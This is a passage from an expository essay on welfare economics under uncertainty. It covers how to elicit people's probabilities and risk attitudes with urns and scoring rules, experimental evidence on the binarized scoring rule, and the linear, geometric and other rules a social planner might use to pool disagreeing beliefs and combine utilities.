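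4. Recalculate the value of the prospect with Carol's curve and the planner's probability.

If the planner only wants to know Carol's belief, a simpler method works. The planner describes a draw from an urn of 1,000 balls, where a red ball gives Carol 100 and any other gives her 16, and asks how many red balls would make the draw as good to her as the original prospect. Because the draw and the prospect have the same stakes, her utilities cancel and the proportion of red balls equals her probability for state one.

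The coin is useful only if people agree on its odds. In their model with two sources of uncertainty, Mongin and Pivato derive this agreement from conditions on preferences rather than assuming it, so a planner could in principle check it.

Both tests also assume that Carol treats vague odds the same way as known odds. If she distrusts vague odds, she might match each of the two states with 400 red balls. That adds up to only 800, so the matches can't both reflect her probabilities. A planner who asked only about state one would mistake her distrust for pessimism.

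### When money matters more in one state

So far the prizes have been well-being levels, but a planner who tests people's choices usually has to offer money, which may matter more to a person in one state than in another. In the standard example, the two states are that the person lives or dies. Someone who buys little life insurance may think death unlikely, or may care little about money paid after they die.

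Suppose state one is a flood that would damage Carol's house, and the 100 and 16 are sums of money. Her utility for a sum x is 2√x after a flood and √x otherwise, and she thinks a flood has probability 1/3. The prospect is then worth 1/3 × 2 × 10 + 2/3 × 4 = 28/3 to her, and a sure 49 is worth 1/3 × 2 × 7 + 2/3 × 7, which is also 28/3. She is therefore indifferent, as is someone who thinks a flood has probability 1/2 and has utility √x in both states. These two people would agree on every choice between sums of money, because each person's probability times utility is the same multiple of √x in both states, 2/3 for Carol and 1/2 for the other person.

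The coin test still gives the right curve here, since Carol values a toss between 100 and 16 at 49 whether or not there is a flood. But the urn test gives the wrong belief. She matches the flood with 500 red balls, and the planner concludes that her probability is 0.5. Smaller stakes don't correct this. If she has the same amount of money in both states, she will still pay half a penny for a ticket that pays a penny after a flood.

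As with the planner whose weights varied by state, Carol's choices reveal only the product p(s) × uₛ(x), where uₛ is her utility for money in state s. Any other probabilities q(s) that are positive in the same states, combined with the utilities uₛ(x) × p(s) / q(s), fit her choices equally well. The planner's valuation depends on which pair of probabilities and utilities is correct.

| Utility of money after a flood, relative to no flood | Probability of a flood that fits Carol's choices | Certainty equivalent at the planner's 0.7 |
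|---|---|---|
| Half | 2/3 | 52 |
| The same | 1/2 | 67 |
| Twice | 1/3 | 80 |

Savage's theorem picks out the middle row because it allows only one utility function for all states. Robert Aumann and Frank Anscombe proved a similar theorem in 1963 using lotteries with known odds. Mongin credits Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane with the point that choosing a single utility function in that theorem partly begs the question. Even when someone ranks lotteries the same way in every state, infinitely many other pairs of probabilities and utilities fit their choices equally well.

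A planner who can measure well-being directly avoids the problem by recording in the table how well off Carol would be with 100 after a flood. But this planner needs information about well-being from something other than Carol's choices.

The planner can also ask hypothetical questions, as in the method of Karni, Schmeidler and Vind that Mongin used to look for the planner's beliefs. Suppose the planner asks Carol which sure sum would be as good as the prospect if a flood had probability 0.5. If money matters equally to her in both states, she should say 49. If it matters twice as much after a flood, the average square root of the payoffs, weighted by how much money matters in each state, is (2 × 10 + 4) / 3 = 8, so she should say 64. If she says 64, the planner can infer the factor of two and combine it with her actual indifference at 49 to find that her probability of a flood is 1/3.

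Mongin worries that people may not understand a question about what they would prefer if they held somebody else's probabilities. The economist Jacques Drèze objected to relying on what people say instead of what they do. His approach uses choices in which people can influence which state occurs. Mongin considers this a more radical departure from standard theory.

Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, also uses actions that change the probability of each result. People choose plans that specify which actions to take and which bets to place, depending on what they learn. The utility of a bet may depend on the result. If people also update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, their choices determine a unique prior. This method seems more promising for floods, which a homeowner can make less likely, than for the bridge, where no single resident can affect the traffic much.

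The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that decision theory improves on everyday explanations of behaviour but, like them, can't separate belief from desire empirically. Mongin (2011) argues that decision theory overcomes some of the limitations of everyday explanations. Carol's case supports a qualified version of Mongin's view. We can separate her belief from her attitude to risk using her choices, but only if we assume how money's value varies between states. Choices between sums of money can't test that assumption.

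### Paying people for accurate reports

Experimenters often ask people for a probability and pay them using a scoring rule, a formula that makes the payment depend on the report and on what happens. Under the quadratic scoring rule, someone who reports r for an event earns 1 − (1 − r)² units of money if it happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. People maximise their expected earnings by reporting the probability they believe. But someone with square-root utility who thinks the probability is 0.8 maximises expected utility by reporting about 0.74, because a less extreme report makes the two payments more equal.

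An experimenter who knows the person's curve can correct for this. At the best report,

p / (1 − p) = r / (1 − r) × u′(1 − r²) / u′(1 − (1 − r)²),

where u′ is the slope of the utility curve. A report of 0.737 corresponds to odds of 2.80. The ratio of the slopes is 1.43, so the true odds are 2.80 × 1.43 = 4, or a probability of 0.8.

Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, developed a method that corrects for risk attitude and probability weighting, the tendency to treat stated chances as larger or smaller than they are. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A truth serum for non-bayesians*, extended the approach to people who don't maximise expected utility. In their experiment, people judged how likely statements were to be true, such as that snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861.

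*Lossed in translation* describes how 93 people in the 2009 study reported probabilities for events with known probabilities from 0.05 to 1. They reported exactly 1/2 in 15.3 per cent of cases, more than three times as often as they should have. Standard expected utility theory doesn't explain this. These reports also limit any correction, because if people with beliefs of 0.4 and 0.6 both report 1/2, no formula can recover their beliefs from the report.

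### Paying in chances of a prize

Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui proposed a different solution in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013). The prize is fixed, and the report affects only the chance of winning it. Because there are only two possible results, anyone who prefers winning should maximise the chance of winning, whatever the shape of their utility curve. In their experiments, this rule brought people's reports closer to the true probabilities than the quadratic rule did.

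Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the rule on students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a computer selected a red or a blue urn, and the experimenters told the students the probability that it was the red one. The students then reported that probability for a chance to win $8. If the probability is 0.8, the chances of winning are as follows.

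| Report | Chance of winning if the urn is red | Chance of winning if the urn is blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting the true probability gives the best overall chance of winning, but reporting 0.7 lowers that chance by only one percentage point and raises the chance of winning in the less likely case from 36 to 51 per cent. The students knew the true probability, so the experimenters could count any report that differed from it as false. They gave separate groups of about 60 students different amounts of information about the payment.

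| What the students learned about the payment | False reports |
|---|---|
| The exact chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% |
| A description of the procedure, without the chances | 24.5% |
| Only that an accurate report gives the best chance | 21.7% |

More information about the incentives made people less truthful. Students who saw the exact chances misreported the probability 52.8 per cent of the time when it wasn't 0.5, and more than half of these false reports lay between the true probability and 0.5. A fifth group saw their chances only after each round, and their rate of false reports rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two.

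To test whether the wording of the question explained the misreporting, Danz and colleagues also asked 162 people to choose between the pairs of chances, and didn't mention beliefs. When the chance of red was 20 per cent, half of them chose a pair closer to equal chances than the best pair, and a fifth chose a more extreme one. The experimenters measured risk attitudes separately and found that they didn't predict who misreported. They found the same when they tested the quadratic rule, although they couldn't rule out risk aversion there. These results cast doubt on corrections that treat risk aversion as the main source of error.

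*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the bias towards the centre, but it used the original data, so it only checks the analysis. More recently, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared the binarized rule with asking people without rewarding accuracy, and with a paid version of the urn question. In the paid version, a person states a matching chance and the computer draws a chance at random. If the drawn chance is higher, the person gets a lottery with that chance of winning the prize. Otherwise the person wins if the event happens. Lying never gets the person a better bet and can get them a worse one.

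The binarized rule led to larger errors than simply asking. The paid urn question also reduced accuracy, though by less, and both took people more time and effort. People who were good with probabilities did better on the paid urn question but not on the binarized rule. The format may matter too. In *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* (2012), Li Hao and Daniel Houser found that a version of the urn method with a clock elicited beliefs more accurately than one in which people declare a number, if enough participants were naive.

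### What the errors do to the planner's estimates

In these laboratory tasks, people don't care which urn the computer picks. A planner asks about things they do care about, such as floods and bridges, and the binarized rule does not correct for the effect of this on their reports. If winning the prize matters twice as much to Carol after a flood, her best report is 0.5 although her belief is 1/3, as with the urn. *Eliciting beliefs* (2013) shows that scoring rules also distort the reports of risk-averse people who have a financial stake in the event or can hedge their prediction with another action.

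A bias towards the centre makes people seem to agree more than they do. Danz and colleagues fitted a simple model to their data and estimated that reports moved about 29 per cent of the way from the truth to 0.5 when the truth was 0.2 or 0.8. If Ann's and Bob's beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2 shifted by that much, they would report 0.71 and 0.29. Something similar happened when participants formed their own beliefs. In a repeat of an earlier study of gender and competition, men put their chance of coming first in a group of four about 15 percentage points higher than women with the same performance. Among participants who saw the exact incentives, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant.

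If the planner uses a person's reported belief to infer their risk attitude, an error in the report also causes an error in the inferred attitude. Suppose someone whose utility equals well-being thinks state one has probability 0.7, and so values a prospect of 100 in state one and 16 otherwise at 74.8. In the same model, reports moved about 15 per cent of the way towards 0.5 when the truth was 0.7, so this person would report 0.67. At that probability the prospect averages only 72.3, so the planner would wrongly conclude that the person enjoys risk. Recovering the utility curve from coin tosses, without using the reported belief, avoids this mistake.

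Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision, such as whether a probability is above some cutoff, because the incentives can then be simpler and stronger. Sometimes that is all the planner needs to know. In the version of the bridge example with a cutoff of 3/7, if everyone's probability is on the same side of the cutoff, any average of those probabilities is too. If people are on different sides, the planner needs their actual probabilities and a way to pool them.

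## Choosing the planner's probability

Suppose the planner knows that Ann gives state one a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.5. Linear pooling takes the arithmetic average, 0.7. Geometric pooling multiplies the two probabilities for each state, takes the square root, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Before rescaling, state one gets √(0.9 × 0.5) and state two gets √(0.1 × 0.5), which is a third as much, so the planner's probability for state one is 0.75. The planner could also treat the two opinions as evidence and form a separate estimate, which could fall outside the range from 0.5 to 0.9.

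The choice of pooling rule can change a decision. Suppose a project leaves everyone at level 10 in state one and at 0 in state two, and the alternative is a sure 7.2 for everyone. A planner who compares expected levels prefers the project under geometric pooling, where its expected level is 7.5, but prefers the sure 7.2 under linear pooling, where the project's expected level is 7.

### Unanimity about agreed odds

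The best-known argument for linear pooling is in Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004). They call an event agreed if everyone gives it the same probability, and they restrict the ex ante Pareto principle to prospects whose outcomes depend only on agreed events. If everyone is indifferent between two such prospects, the planner must be too. This restricted principle covers a bet on a fair coin but not the bridge example, because the two groups disagree about the traffic.

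Gilboa and his co-authors assume that the planner and every individual maximise subjective expected utility, and that everyone's beliefs are finely divisible, so that any event with a positive probability can be split into less likely ones. They prove that the planner satisfies the restricted principle exactly when the planner's probability is a weighted sum of individual probabilities, with weights that add up to 1, and the planner's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

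The result for utilities comes from Harsanyi's theorem. When beliefs are divisible, people who disagree about almost everything still agree on the probabilities of some events. Ann and Bob disagree about the probability of state one, but they can split each state into two parts that both find equally likely. Both then give probability 1/2 to the event made up of one part of each state. Lyapunov's theorem guarantees that such events exist for any probability and any number of people. The planner can therefore use events whose probabilities everyone agrees on to build all the lotteries in Harsanyi's theorem, so the theorem applies.

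The result for beliefs is more surprising, because the principle never mentions disputed events. The proof works as follows.

1. Suppose everyone gives an event E probability 1/2. Take two outcomes, x and y, such that the planner prefers x. One prospect gives x if E occurs and y otherwise, and another gives y if E occurs and x otherwise. Everyone is indifferent between them, whatever their tastes, so the planner must be too. The planner must therefore also give E probability 1/2.

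2. Now suppose Ann gives two events F and G the same probability, 0.9, and Bob gives both 0.5, but the planner gives F 0.7 and G 0.6. By Lyapunov's theorem, there is an event whose probability, for each of the three, is halfway between the probability that F occurs and the probability that G doesn't. Ann gives this event (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5, and Bob gives it (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5. The planner gives it (0.7 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.55, which contradicts step 1. So the planner's probability for an event can depend only on the probabilities that Ann and Bob give it.

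3. Lyapunov's theorem also provides an event halfway between any two events, or at any other point between them, in everyone's probabilities at once. If Ann's and Bob's probabilities for an event lie halfway between their probabilities for two others, the planner's must as well. The planner's probability is therefore a linear function of theirs.

4. Everyone gives an impossible event probability 0 and a certain event probability 1. The linear function therefore has no constant term, and its weights add up to 1.

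The theorem places few restrictions on the weights. The weight on Bob's belief may be negative, so that the planner's probability falls when Bob's rises. Gilboa and his co-authors note that stronger unanimity conditions, like those Harsanyi used, would rule out negative weights. The weights on beliefs needn't match the weights on utilities. A planner could take the probability of a flood entirely from a hydrologist and still count everyone's well-being equally.

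If the planner gives the Islanders and Mainlanders equal weight, linear pooling gives each direction of traffic a probability of 0.5. The planner still rejects the original bridge, as they would at any probability. In the version where the Mainlanders lose only 2 from traffic from the island, 0.5 is above the cutoff of 3/7, so the planner builds the bridge.

### Where the weights come from

Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, reach the same pair of averages from another restriction on unanimity, which they call the belief-proof Pareto condition. It counts unanimous preferences only for beliefs that society can consider reasonable. The condition makes the weights nonnegative but doesn't determine their size. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe related rules for people who hold sets of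 probabilities.

Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, does determine the weights, by requiring the planner to be consistent across different combinations of preferences. The main axiom applies when the planner is indifferent between two prospects and one person is indifferent between all prospects. If that person comes to prefer the first of the two, and their new belief gives the outcomes of each prospect the same probabilities as the planner's belief did, the planner must then prefer the first prospect too. Another axiom requires that people's preferences about redundant prospects, which everyone finds exactly as good as others on offer, not affect how the planner ranks the rest.

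Brandl adds four milder axioms: the planner is indifferent if everyone is, nobody can impose their belief on the planner, the ranking changes continuously with people's preferences, and everyone counts alike. With at least three people and four outcomes, the only rule that satisfies all six axioms is to take the unweighted average of people's beliefs and add up their utilities, after rescaling each person's utility to run from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best.

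One of Brandl's examples resembles the duel. Ann gives state one a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1. A risky prospect leads to outcome a in state one and b in state two, and the alternative is outcome c for sure.

| | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Expected value of the risky prospect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Planner, with each state at 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 1 |

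Ann is indifferent between the risky prospect and c, and Bob prefers the risky prospect, but their reasons conflict, as the duellists' do. The planner chooses c because its total value is 1.7, while a and b each have a total value of 1.

The equal weights seem fair if people have thought about the question equally well, but they give a hydrologist's view of a flood no more influence than anyone else's. The rule also leaves out people who are indifferent between all prospects, because their choices reveal no belief. A specialist with no stake in the decision would therefore have no influence, even if they might be the planner's best source.

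Another option is to let people settle the weights themselves through discussion. Billot and Qu (2022), in *Deliberative Democracy and Utilitarianism*, use a model in which people meet repeatedly, and each person replaces their belief with an average of everyone's, weighted by their confidence in each person. Suppose Ann moves halfway towards Bob in each round and Bob moves a quarter of the way towards Ann. Their beliefs go from 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.6, then to 0.65 and 0.625, and eventually converge to about 0.633. The result is a linear pool in which Bob has twice Ann's weight because he moved more slowly. The planner doesn't have to choose the weights, but stubbornness can raise a person's weight as much as knowledge does.

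### Evidence that arrives after the pooling

Under linear pooling, the planner's probability can depend on whether beliefs are pooled before or after evidence arrives. Suppose Ann and Bob still give state one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and then see evidence that they agree is three times likelier in state two than in state one. By Bayes' rule, each divides their odds on state one by three. Ann's odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1, a probability of 0.75, and Bob's fall from 1:1 to 1:3, a probability of 0.25.

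| | Probability before the evidence | Planner pools, then updates | Ann and Bob update, then planner pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 0.7 | 0.4375 | 0.5 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With linear pooling, the planner's probability depends on whether the planner pools opinions before or after the evidence arrives, and this can make the planner abandon a plan. Suppose the project that pays 10 in state one competes with a sure 4.7. The planner decides in advance to reject the project if the evidence turns up, because the project would then be worth 4.375. When it does turn up, the planner asks Ann and Bob again, gets an average probability of 0.5, values the project at 5 and accepts it.

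Geometric pooling avoids this because the evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, here 1/3, and so multiplies their geometric average by 1/3 as well. Updating the arithmetic average of probabilities, 0.7, gives more weight to Bob, who had thought the evidence more likely than Ann had. His weight rises from 1/2 to 5/8, and the updated probability is 3/8 × 0.75 + 5/8 × 0.25 = 0.4375. A planner who pools again with equal weights ignores that shift and gets 0.5.

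In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021), this consistency requirement becomes an argument for geometric pooling. If there are at least three states, geometric pooling is the only method that meets three conditions:

- when everyone learns that some event has occurred, it makes no difference whether the planner updates before or after pooling;
- if everyone holds the same belief, the planner adopts it;
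- the planner's belief changes continuously with people's beliefs.

Dietrich proves a matching result for preferences. A planner who is consistent in this way and respects unanimous indifference whenever people share all their beliefs must pool beliefs geometrically and add up weighted utilities. The proof excludes the case of two states because learning that an event has occurred would then either give people no information or reveal the true state. The evidence in the table instead changes the odds without ruling out either state. Geometric pooling also handles such evidence consistently, though it isn't the only method that does.

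Dietrich illustrates the problem with a new version of the duel. The first man may be stronger, the second may be stronger, or they may be equally strong but the second has a better weapon. Winning is worth 1 to each man. Losing is worth −5 to the first and 0 to the second, who doesn't mind dying. With equal weights, the group's utility is 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does.

| | First man stronger | Second man stronger | Second man better armed | Value of the duel |
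|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second man | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Linear pooling | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.75 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.37 | −0.74 |

Both men want to fight, and under either method the planner forbids it. Then everyone learns that the second man has no better weapon. If the planner updates the linear pool, the duel is worth 0.08 and the planner should allow it, but if the men update and the planner pools again, it is worth −0.19 and the planner should still forbid it. With geometric pooling, the duel is worth 0.01 whether updating comes before or after pooling. Dietrich notes that letting the linear pool's weights depend on people's current preferences doesn't fix this unless one person's belief gets all the weight.

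Linear pooling has the advantage that it doesn't depend on how finely the planner describes the states. Suppose the planner divides state two into two parts. Ann gives the parts 0.08 and 0.02, and Bob gives them 0.1 and 0.4. Neither has changed their probability for state one, so linear pooling still gives it 0.7. Geometric pooling now gives it 0.79 instead of 0.75, because Ann and Bob disagree about the parts, and multiplying their probabilities lowers the pooled probability of states on which they disagree. This is a drawback for a planner who wants to avoid the reversals that Hild and his colleagues described.

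Dietrich replies that an ideally rational group has a fixed and complete set of states, so it never has to divide them further. He adds that real people often change their probabilities when somebody points out possibilities they hadn't considered, so even a linear pool may change when the planner refines the states. These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. Ideally rational groups don't make real decisions, and a planner who can reverse a decision by splitting a state has a problem even when nobody's beliefs change.

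### Complementary ignorance

Both kinds of pooling use people's probabilities regardless of how people arrived at them. This goes wrong in Mongin's urn example and in another example from Mongin and Pivato, who call the problem complementary ignorance.

1. Somebody draws a card at random from a deck with one joker. Alice and Bob each give probability 0.49 to a red card, 0.49 to a black card and 0.02 to the joker. One bet pays both of them 1 if the card is red or black. The other pays both of them 1 if it is the joker. The first bet is worth 0.98 to each of them and the second 0.02.

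2. Alice learns privately that the card isn't black, and Bob learns privately that it isn't red. Alice now gives a red card 0.96 and the joker 0.04. Bob gives a black card 0.96 and the joker 0.04.

3. They still agree about the odds that matter for the bets. Each gives the joker 0.04, so each values the bet against the joker at 0.96 and the bet on it at 0.04. Both bets depend only on agreed events, so the principle proposed by Gilboa and his co-authors makes the planner prefer the bet against the joker.

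4. But if the card is neither black nor red, it must be the joker. The bet that everyone prefers is certain to lose.

Linear pooling gives the same wrong answer, because the average of 0.04 and 0.04 is 0.04. Averaging the beliefs Alice and Bob held at the start and then updating on what each has learned does give the joker probability 1, but Mongin and Pivato point out that the planner can see this from the two current beliefs alone, so the averaging adds nothing. They also argue against defending the theorem as a claim about beliefs people hold before they receive any information. The line between those beliefs and later ones is partly a matter of convention, they say, since almost any belief that matters for policy already reflects some information. They find the same flaw in several later proposals that restrict ex ante Pareto in other ways.

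Requiring the planner to agree on the probabilities too doesn't help. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) gives an example in which two people and the planner each receive private information and assign an event probability 3/4, but any two of them could combine their information and work out that the event hasn't occurred.

Geometric pooling does better with the cards if the planner asks about all three possibilities. Alice gives a black card probability 0 and Bob gives a red card probability 0, so the products for both are 0 and the joker gets probability 1. Any state that one person has ruled out gets a pooled probability of 0. But if the planner asks only whether the card is the joker, Alice and Bob both say 0.04, so the pooled probability is also 0.04. Mongin's urn, in which Ann and Bob each drew a white ball, works the same way.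 If the planner asks each of them about every combination of two draws, geometric pooling correctly gives probability 1 to both balls being white. If the planner asks only whether the number of white balls is even, geometric pooling gives an even number probability 0.1.

Dietrich sees complementary ignorance as one case of a wider problem, in which people share a belief but hold it for conflicting reasons. Some people may think that leaving the European Union harmed the British economy because the government's advisers said it would and the advisers are reliable. Others may think so because the advisers denied it and are usually wrong. Both groups would prefer the same policy, but they disagree about everything that led them to their shared belief. Dietrich therefore applies the Pareto principle only when people share all their beliefs. This makes the principle very weak, since hardly any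 real population meets the condition.

### Leaving the planner's belief free

Mongin and Pivato draw a different conclusion from the cards. Their Theorem 1 kept ex ante Pareto and left the planner without a probability for the disputed source of uncertainty. Theorem 2 gives the planner such a probability and weakens ex ante Pareto instead. As before, s is the state of the disputed source, such as the direction of the traffic, and o is the result of something like a coin toss. The planner satisfies ex post Pareto and has consistent preferences about both sources, which don't change when one of them is settled, and so does every individual. The planner has to follow unanimous preferences only between prospects that depend on the coin, once the traffic is settled. Together these assumptions imply that the planner ranks prospects by

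W(f) = Σₛ Σₒ π(s) × q(o) × [r₁u₁(w₁(s, o)) + … + rₙuₙ(wₙ(s, o))],

where the r's are positive weights. Everyone uses the same probabilities q for the coin. For the traffic, each individual has their own probabilities, and the planner has π, which the assumptions don't connect to theirs.

The planner can't respect many more unanimous preferences than this. If the planner also had to respect unanimous preferences about the traffic once the coin toss is settled, every individual's belief would have to equal π.

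In the card example, the draw is a disputed source, so Alice and Bob's agreement doesn't bind the planner, who can give the joker probability 1, but also 0.04 or 0.5. The theorem even allows the planner to give a flood probability 0.6 when everyone in the population thinks it is 0.1. Mongin and Pivato claim only that their theorem avoids giving a wrong answer, which is fair. It requires the planner to combine utilities by a weighted sum and leaves the probability to be settled in some other way.

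Pivato and Tchouante defend that division of labour. They regard choosing the planner's probability as a problem of knowledge and choosing how to combine people's utilities as a problem of ethics, and see no reason why one theorem should solve both. Their own version replaces the coin whose odds everyone accepts with a phenomenon that the mathematician Henri Poincaré used to explain why people can agree on the odds of a roulette wheel without knowing exactly how it works.

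Suppose Ann and Bob disagree about what fraction of a valley a flood will cover. Ann expects a large flood, so her probability density at fraction x is 2x. Bob expects a small one, so his is 2 − 2x. We then ask each of them how likely it is that a given decimal digit of the fraction will be 5 or more.

| Digit | Ann's probability | Bob's probability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.525 | 0.475 |
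| Third | 0.5025 | 0.4975 |

They disagree strongly about the flood, but the third digit is almost a fair coin for both of them, and later digits are closer still. Pivato and Tchouante call bets on such a sequence almost-objective. Their Pareto condition is very weak. If everyone prefers one sequence of bets to another as the digits get finer, the planner must not end up with the opposite preference. If everyone ranks some pair of lotteries the same way, the condition holds exactly when the planner's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, with no negative weights. The condition doesn't restrict the planner's belief.

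Complementary ignorance has much less effect on this condition. If Ann learns privately that the flood will cover more than half the valley, her probabilities for the first digit change a lot, but she still gives each value of a distant digit a probability of about 1/10. Private information therefore can't create a misleading agreement about bets on distant digits.

Pivato and Tchouante treat beliefs separately, with a Pareto condition for prospects that have the same two outcomes, which everyone ranks the same way. These prospects differ only in how likely the better outcome is. If everyone has exact probabilities, the condition holds if and only if the planner's probability is a weighted average of the individual probabilities. A planner can accept the condition about utilities and reject this one, and sometimes should. For example, both bets on the card pay either 1 or 0, so this condition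 would make the planner bet against the joker.

### What people's opinions are based on

The card example shows that the planner needs to know what people's opinions are based on. The planner also needs to know this about Ann and Bob, whose probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 could have arisen in several ways. In the first three rows of the table, they start with the same belief and update correctly on whatever evidence they see.

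| How Ann and Bob arrived at 0.9 and 0.5 | Probability that combines what they know |
|---|---|
| Both began at 0.5, and only Ann has seen evidence | 0.9 |
| Both began at 0.9, and only Bob has seen evidence | 0.5 |
| Both began at 0.75, and each has seen separate evidence | 0.75 |
| Both have seen the same evidence and judge it differently | No single answer |

In the first row, Bob's probability is 0.5 only because he hasn't heard Ann's evidence, so averaging would give that evidence too little weight. In the third row, Ann's evidence triples the odds on state one and Bob's divides them by three. Geometric pooling gives the right probability here, but only because the two effects happen to cancel out. The planner can tell these cases apart only by asking people for their reasons as well as their probabilities.

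Averaging is most defensible in the last row, where people have the same information and the planner has no reason to think one of them has better judgment. In that case, geometric pooling suits a planner who expects to learn more and wants to carry out plans made in advance, and linear pooling suits one who will have to keep describing the states in finer detail.

The planner's probability should also depend on whether people's beliefs come from the same evidence. Suppose Ann and Bob both began at 0.5 and both now give state one a probability of 0.8. If they read the same forecast, the planner should use 0.8. If each saw separate evidence that is four times as likely in state one as in state two, the odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, and the probability is about 0.94. Linear and geometric pooling give 0.8 in both cases. Dietrich's requirement that the planner adopt any belief that everyone shares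 is therefore right when people have the same evidence but wrong when they have separate evidence.

A planner who doesn't notice that several opinions share a source gives that source too much weight. If two of Ann's friends adopt her probability of 0.9 after talking to her, the average of the four opinions rises from 0.7 to 0.8, although nobody has learned anything new about the states. The planner could correct for this by splitting one person's weight among Ann and her friends, but would first have to find out where the friends got their number.

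A planner who forms a separate estimate can take all of this into account, but people then have to trust the planner's judgement. In the version of the bridge example with a cutoff of 3/7, a planner who already wants to build can justify it by announcing a probability of 0.45, and Theorem 2 does not rule this out. Requiring the planner to use an average of published opinions prevents such announcements.

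On the other hand, averaging gives people a reason to exaggerate, even if they all want the best decision. Suppose the planner averages reports from Ann and Bob, who each want the result to match their own belief. Ann believes the probability is 0.9 and reports 1, while Bob believes it is 0.5 and reports 0. The planner gets 0.5, which is Bob's belief, instead of the true average of 0.7. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) describes a case in which the pooled belief is the median of the two true beliefs and 1/2, and reports are typically polarised whatever people believe. The scoring rules described earlier don't remove this incentive, because the people reporting care about the decision as well as the prize.

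A planner who is accountable for the decision could publish both the average and the estimate used, and explain any difference by naming the information behind it. In the card example, the planner need only say that Alice has ruled out black and Bob has ruled out red. A planner who can't name such information has no better claim to know the odds than Ann or Bob, and should probably use the average.

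## Combining risk attitudes state by state

A planner who has settled on a probability still has to decide how much risk to take on people's behalf, and people who agree about the odds may accept different amounts of risk. Fleurbaey's original formula doesn't allow for these differences, because it measures everyone's interests by a plain average of well-being levels. Fleurbaey and Zuber extended it to people with different risk attitudes.

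### The procedure

The planner uses two separate kinds of curve, one after the other. The planner's inequality function describes how much well-being the planner would give up to make a sure outcome more equal. Each person's utility curve describes how much risk that person accepts.

1. In each state, the planner replaces everyone's well-being levels with the equally distributed equivalent. The result is an equal-risk prospect.
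2. For each person, the planner calculates the expected utility of this equal-risk prospect, using that person's utility curve and the planner's probability.
3. The planner adds up these expected utilities, with a weight on each person.

As a formula,

W(f) = Σᵢ aᵢ × Σₛ π(s) × uᵢ(e(w₁(s), …, wₙ(s))),

where aᵢ is the weight on person i and e is the equally distributed equivalent.

Suppose plan F gives Ann 64 and Bob 144 in state one, and gives Ann 36 and Bob 4 in state two. Plan G gives each of them 52 for sure. The planner judges an outcome by the average of the square roots of people's levels. In state one the average is (8 + 12) / 2 = 10, the same as if each had 100. In state two it is (6 + 2) / 2 = 4, the same as if each had 16. The planner therefore treats F as a gamble that leaves both at 100 or both at 16.

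Ann's utility is 10 times the square root of her well-being, and Bob's equals his well-being. If π is the probability of state one, the gamble F gives Ann an expected utility of 40 + 60π and Bob 16 + 84π. Plan G gives them utilities of 72.1 and 52. With equal weights, the planner prefers F if 56 + 144π is more than 124.1, that is, if π is above about 0.473.

| Weights | The planner prefers F if state one's probability is above |
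|---|---|
| All on Bob | 0.429 |
| Equal | 0.473 |
| All on Ann | 0.535 |

The weights matter only if the planner's probability is between 0.429 and 0.535. Above that range, the equalised version of F ranks higher than G under both curves, and below it G ranks higher under both.

The second step is odd. Under F, Ann gets 64 or 36 and Bob gets 144 or 4, but the planner applies their curves to a gamble between 100 and 16 that neither of them faces. The curves therefore no longer show what each person wants for themselves. They act more like two opinions about how cautious a society should be when everyone shares the same risk.

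### Where the weighted sum comes from

Fleurbaey and Zuber's Theorem 1 derives this formula from three requirements. The planner's ranking of prospects must agree with the planner's ranking of sure outcomes. The planner must maximise the expected value of some continuous function of people's well-being levels. The planner must satisfy Pareto for equal risk, which now compares equal-risk prospects by each person's expected utility rather than by a plain average. The theorem also assumes that everyone's expected utility is calculated with the planner's probability and that any event can be split into parts of any relative likelihood.

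The proof applies Harsanyi's theorem to equal-risk prospects only.

1. A planner who maximises an expected value satisfies statewise dominance. The planner therefore finds every prospect exactly as good as its equalised version, and needs to compare only equal-risk prospects.
2. An equal-risk prospect amounts to a lottery over well-being levels that everyone shares. Because events can be split freely, the planner can build any such lottery.
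3. Over these lotteries, the planner and all the individuals maximise expected utility with the same probabilities, and the planner follows unanimous preferences. These are Harsanyi's conditions. The planner's utility for a shared level x must therefore be a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x), plus a constant, with no negative weights.

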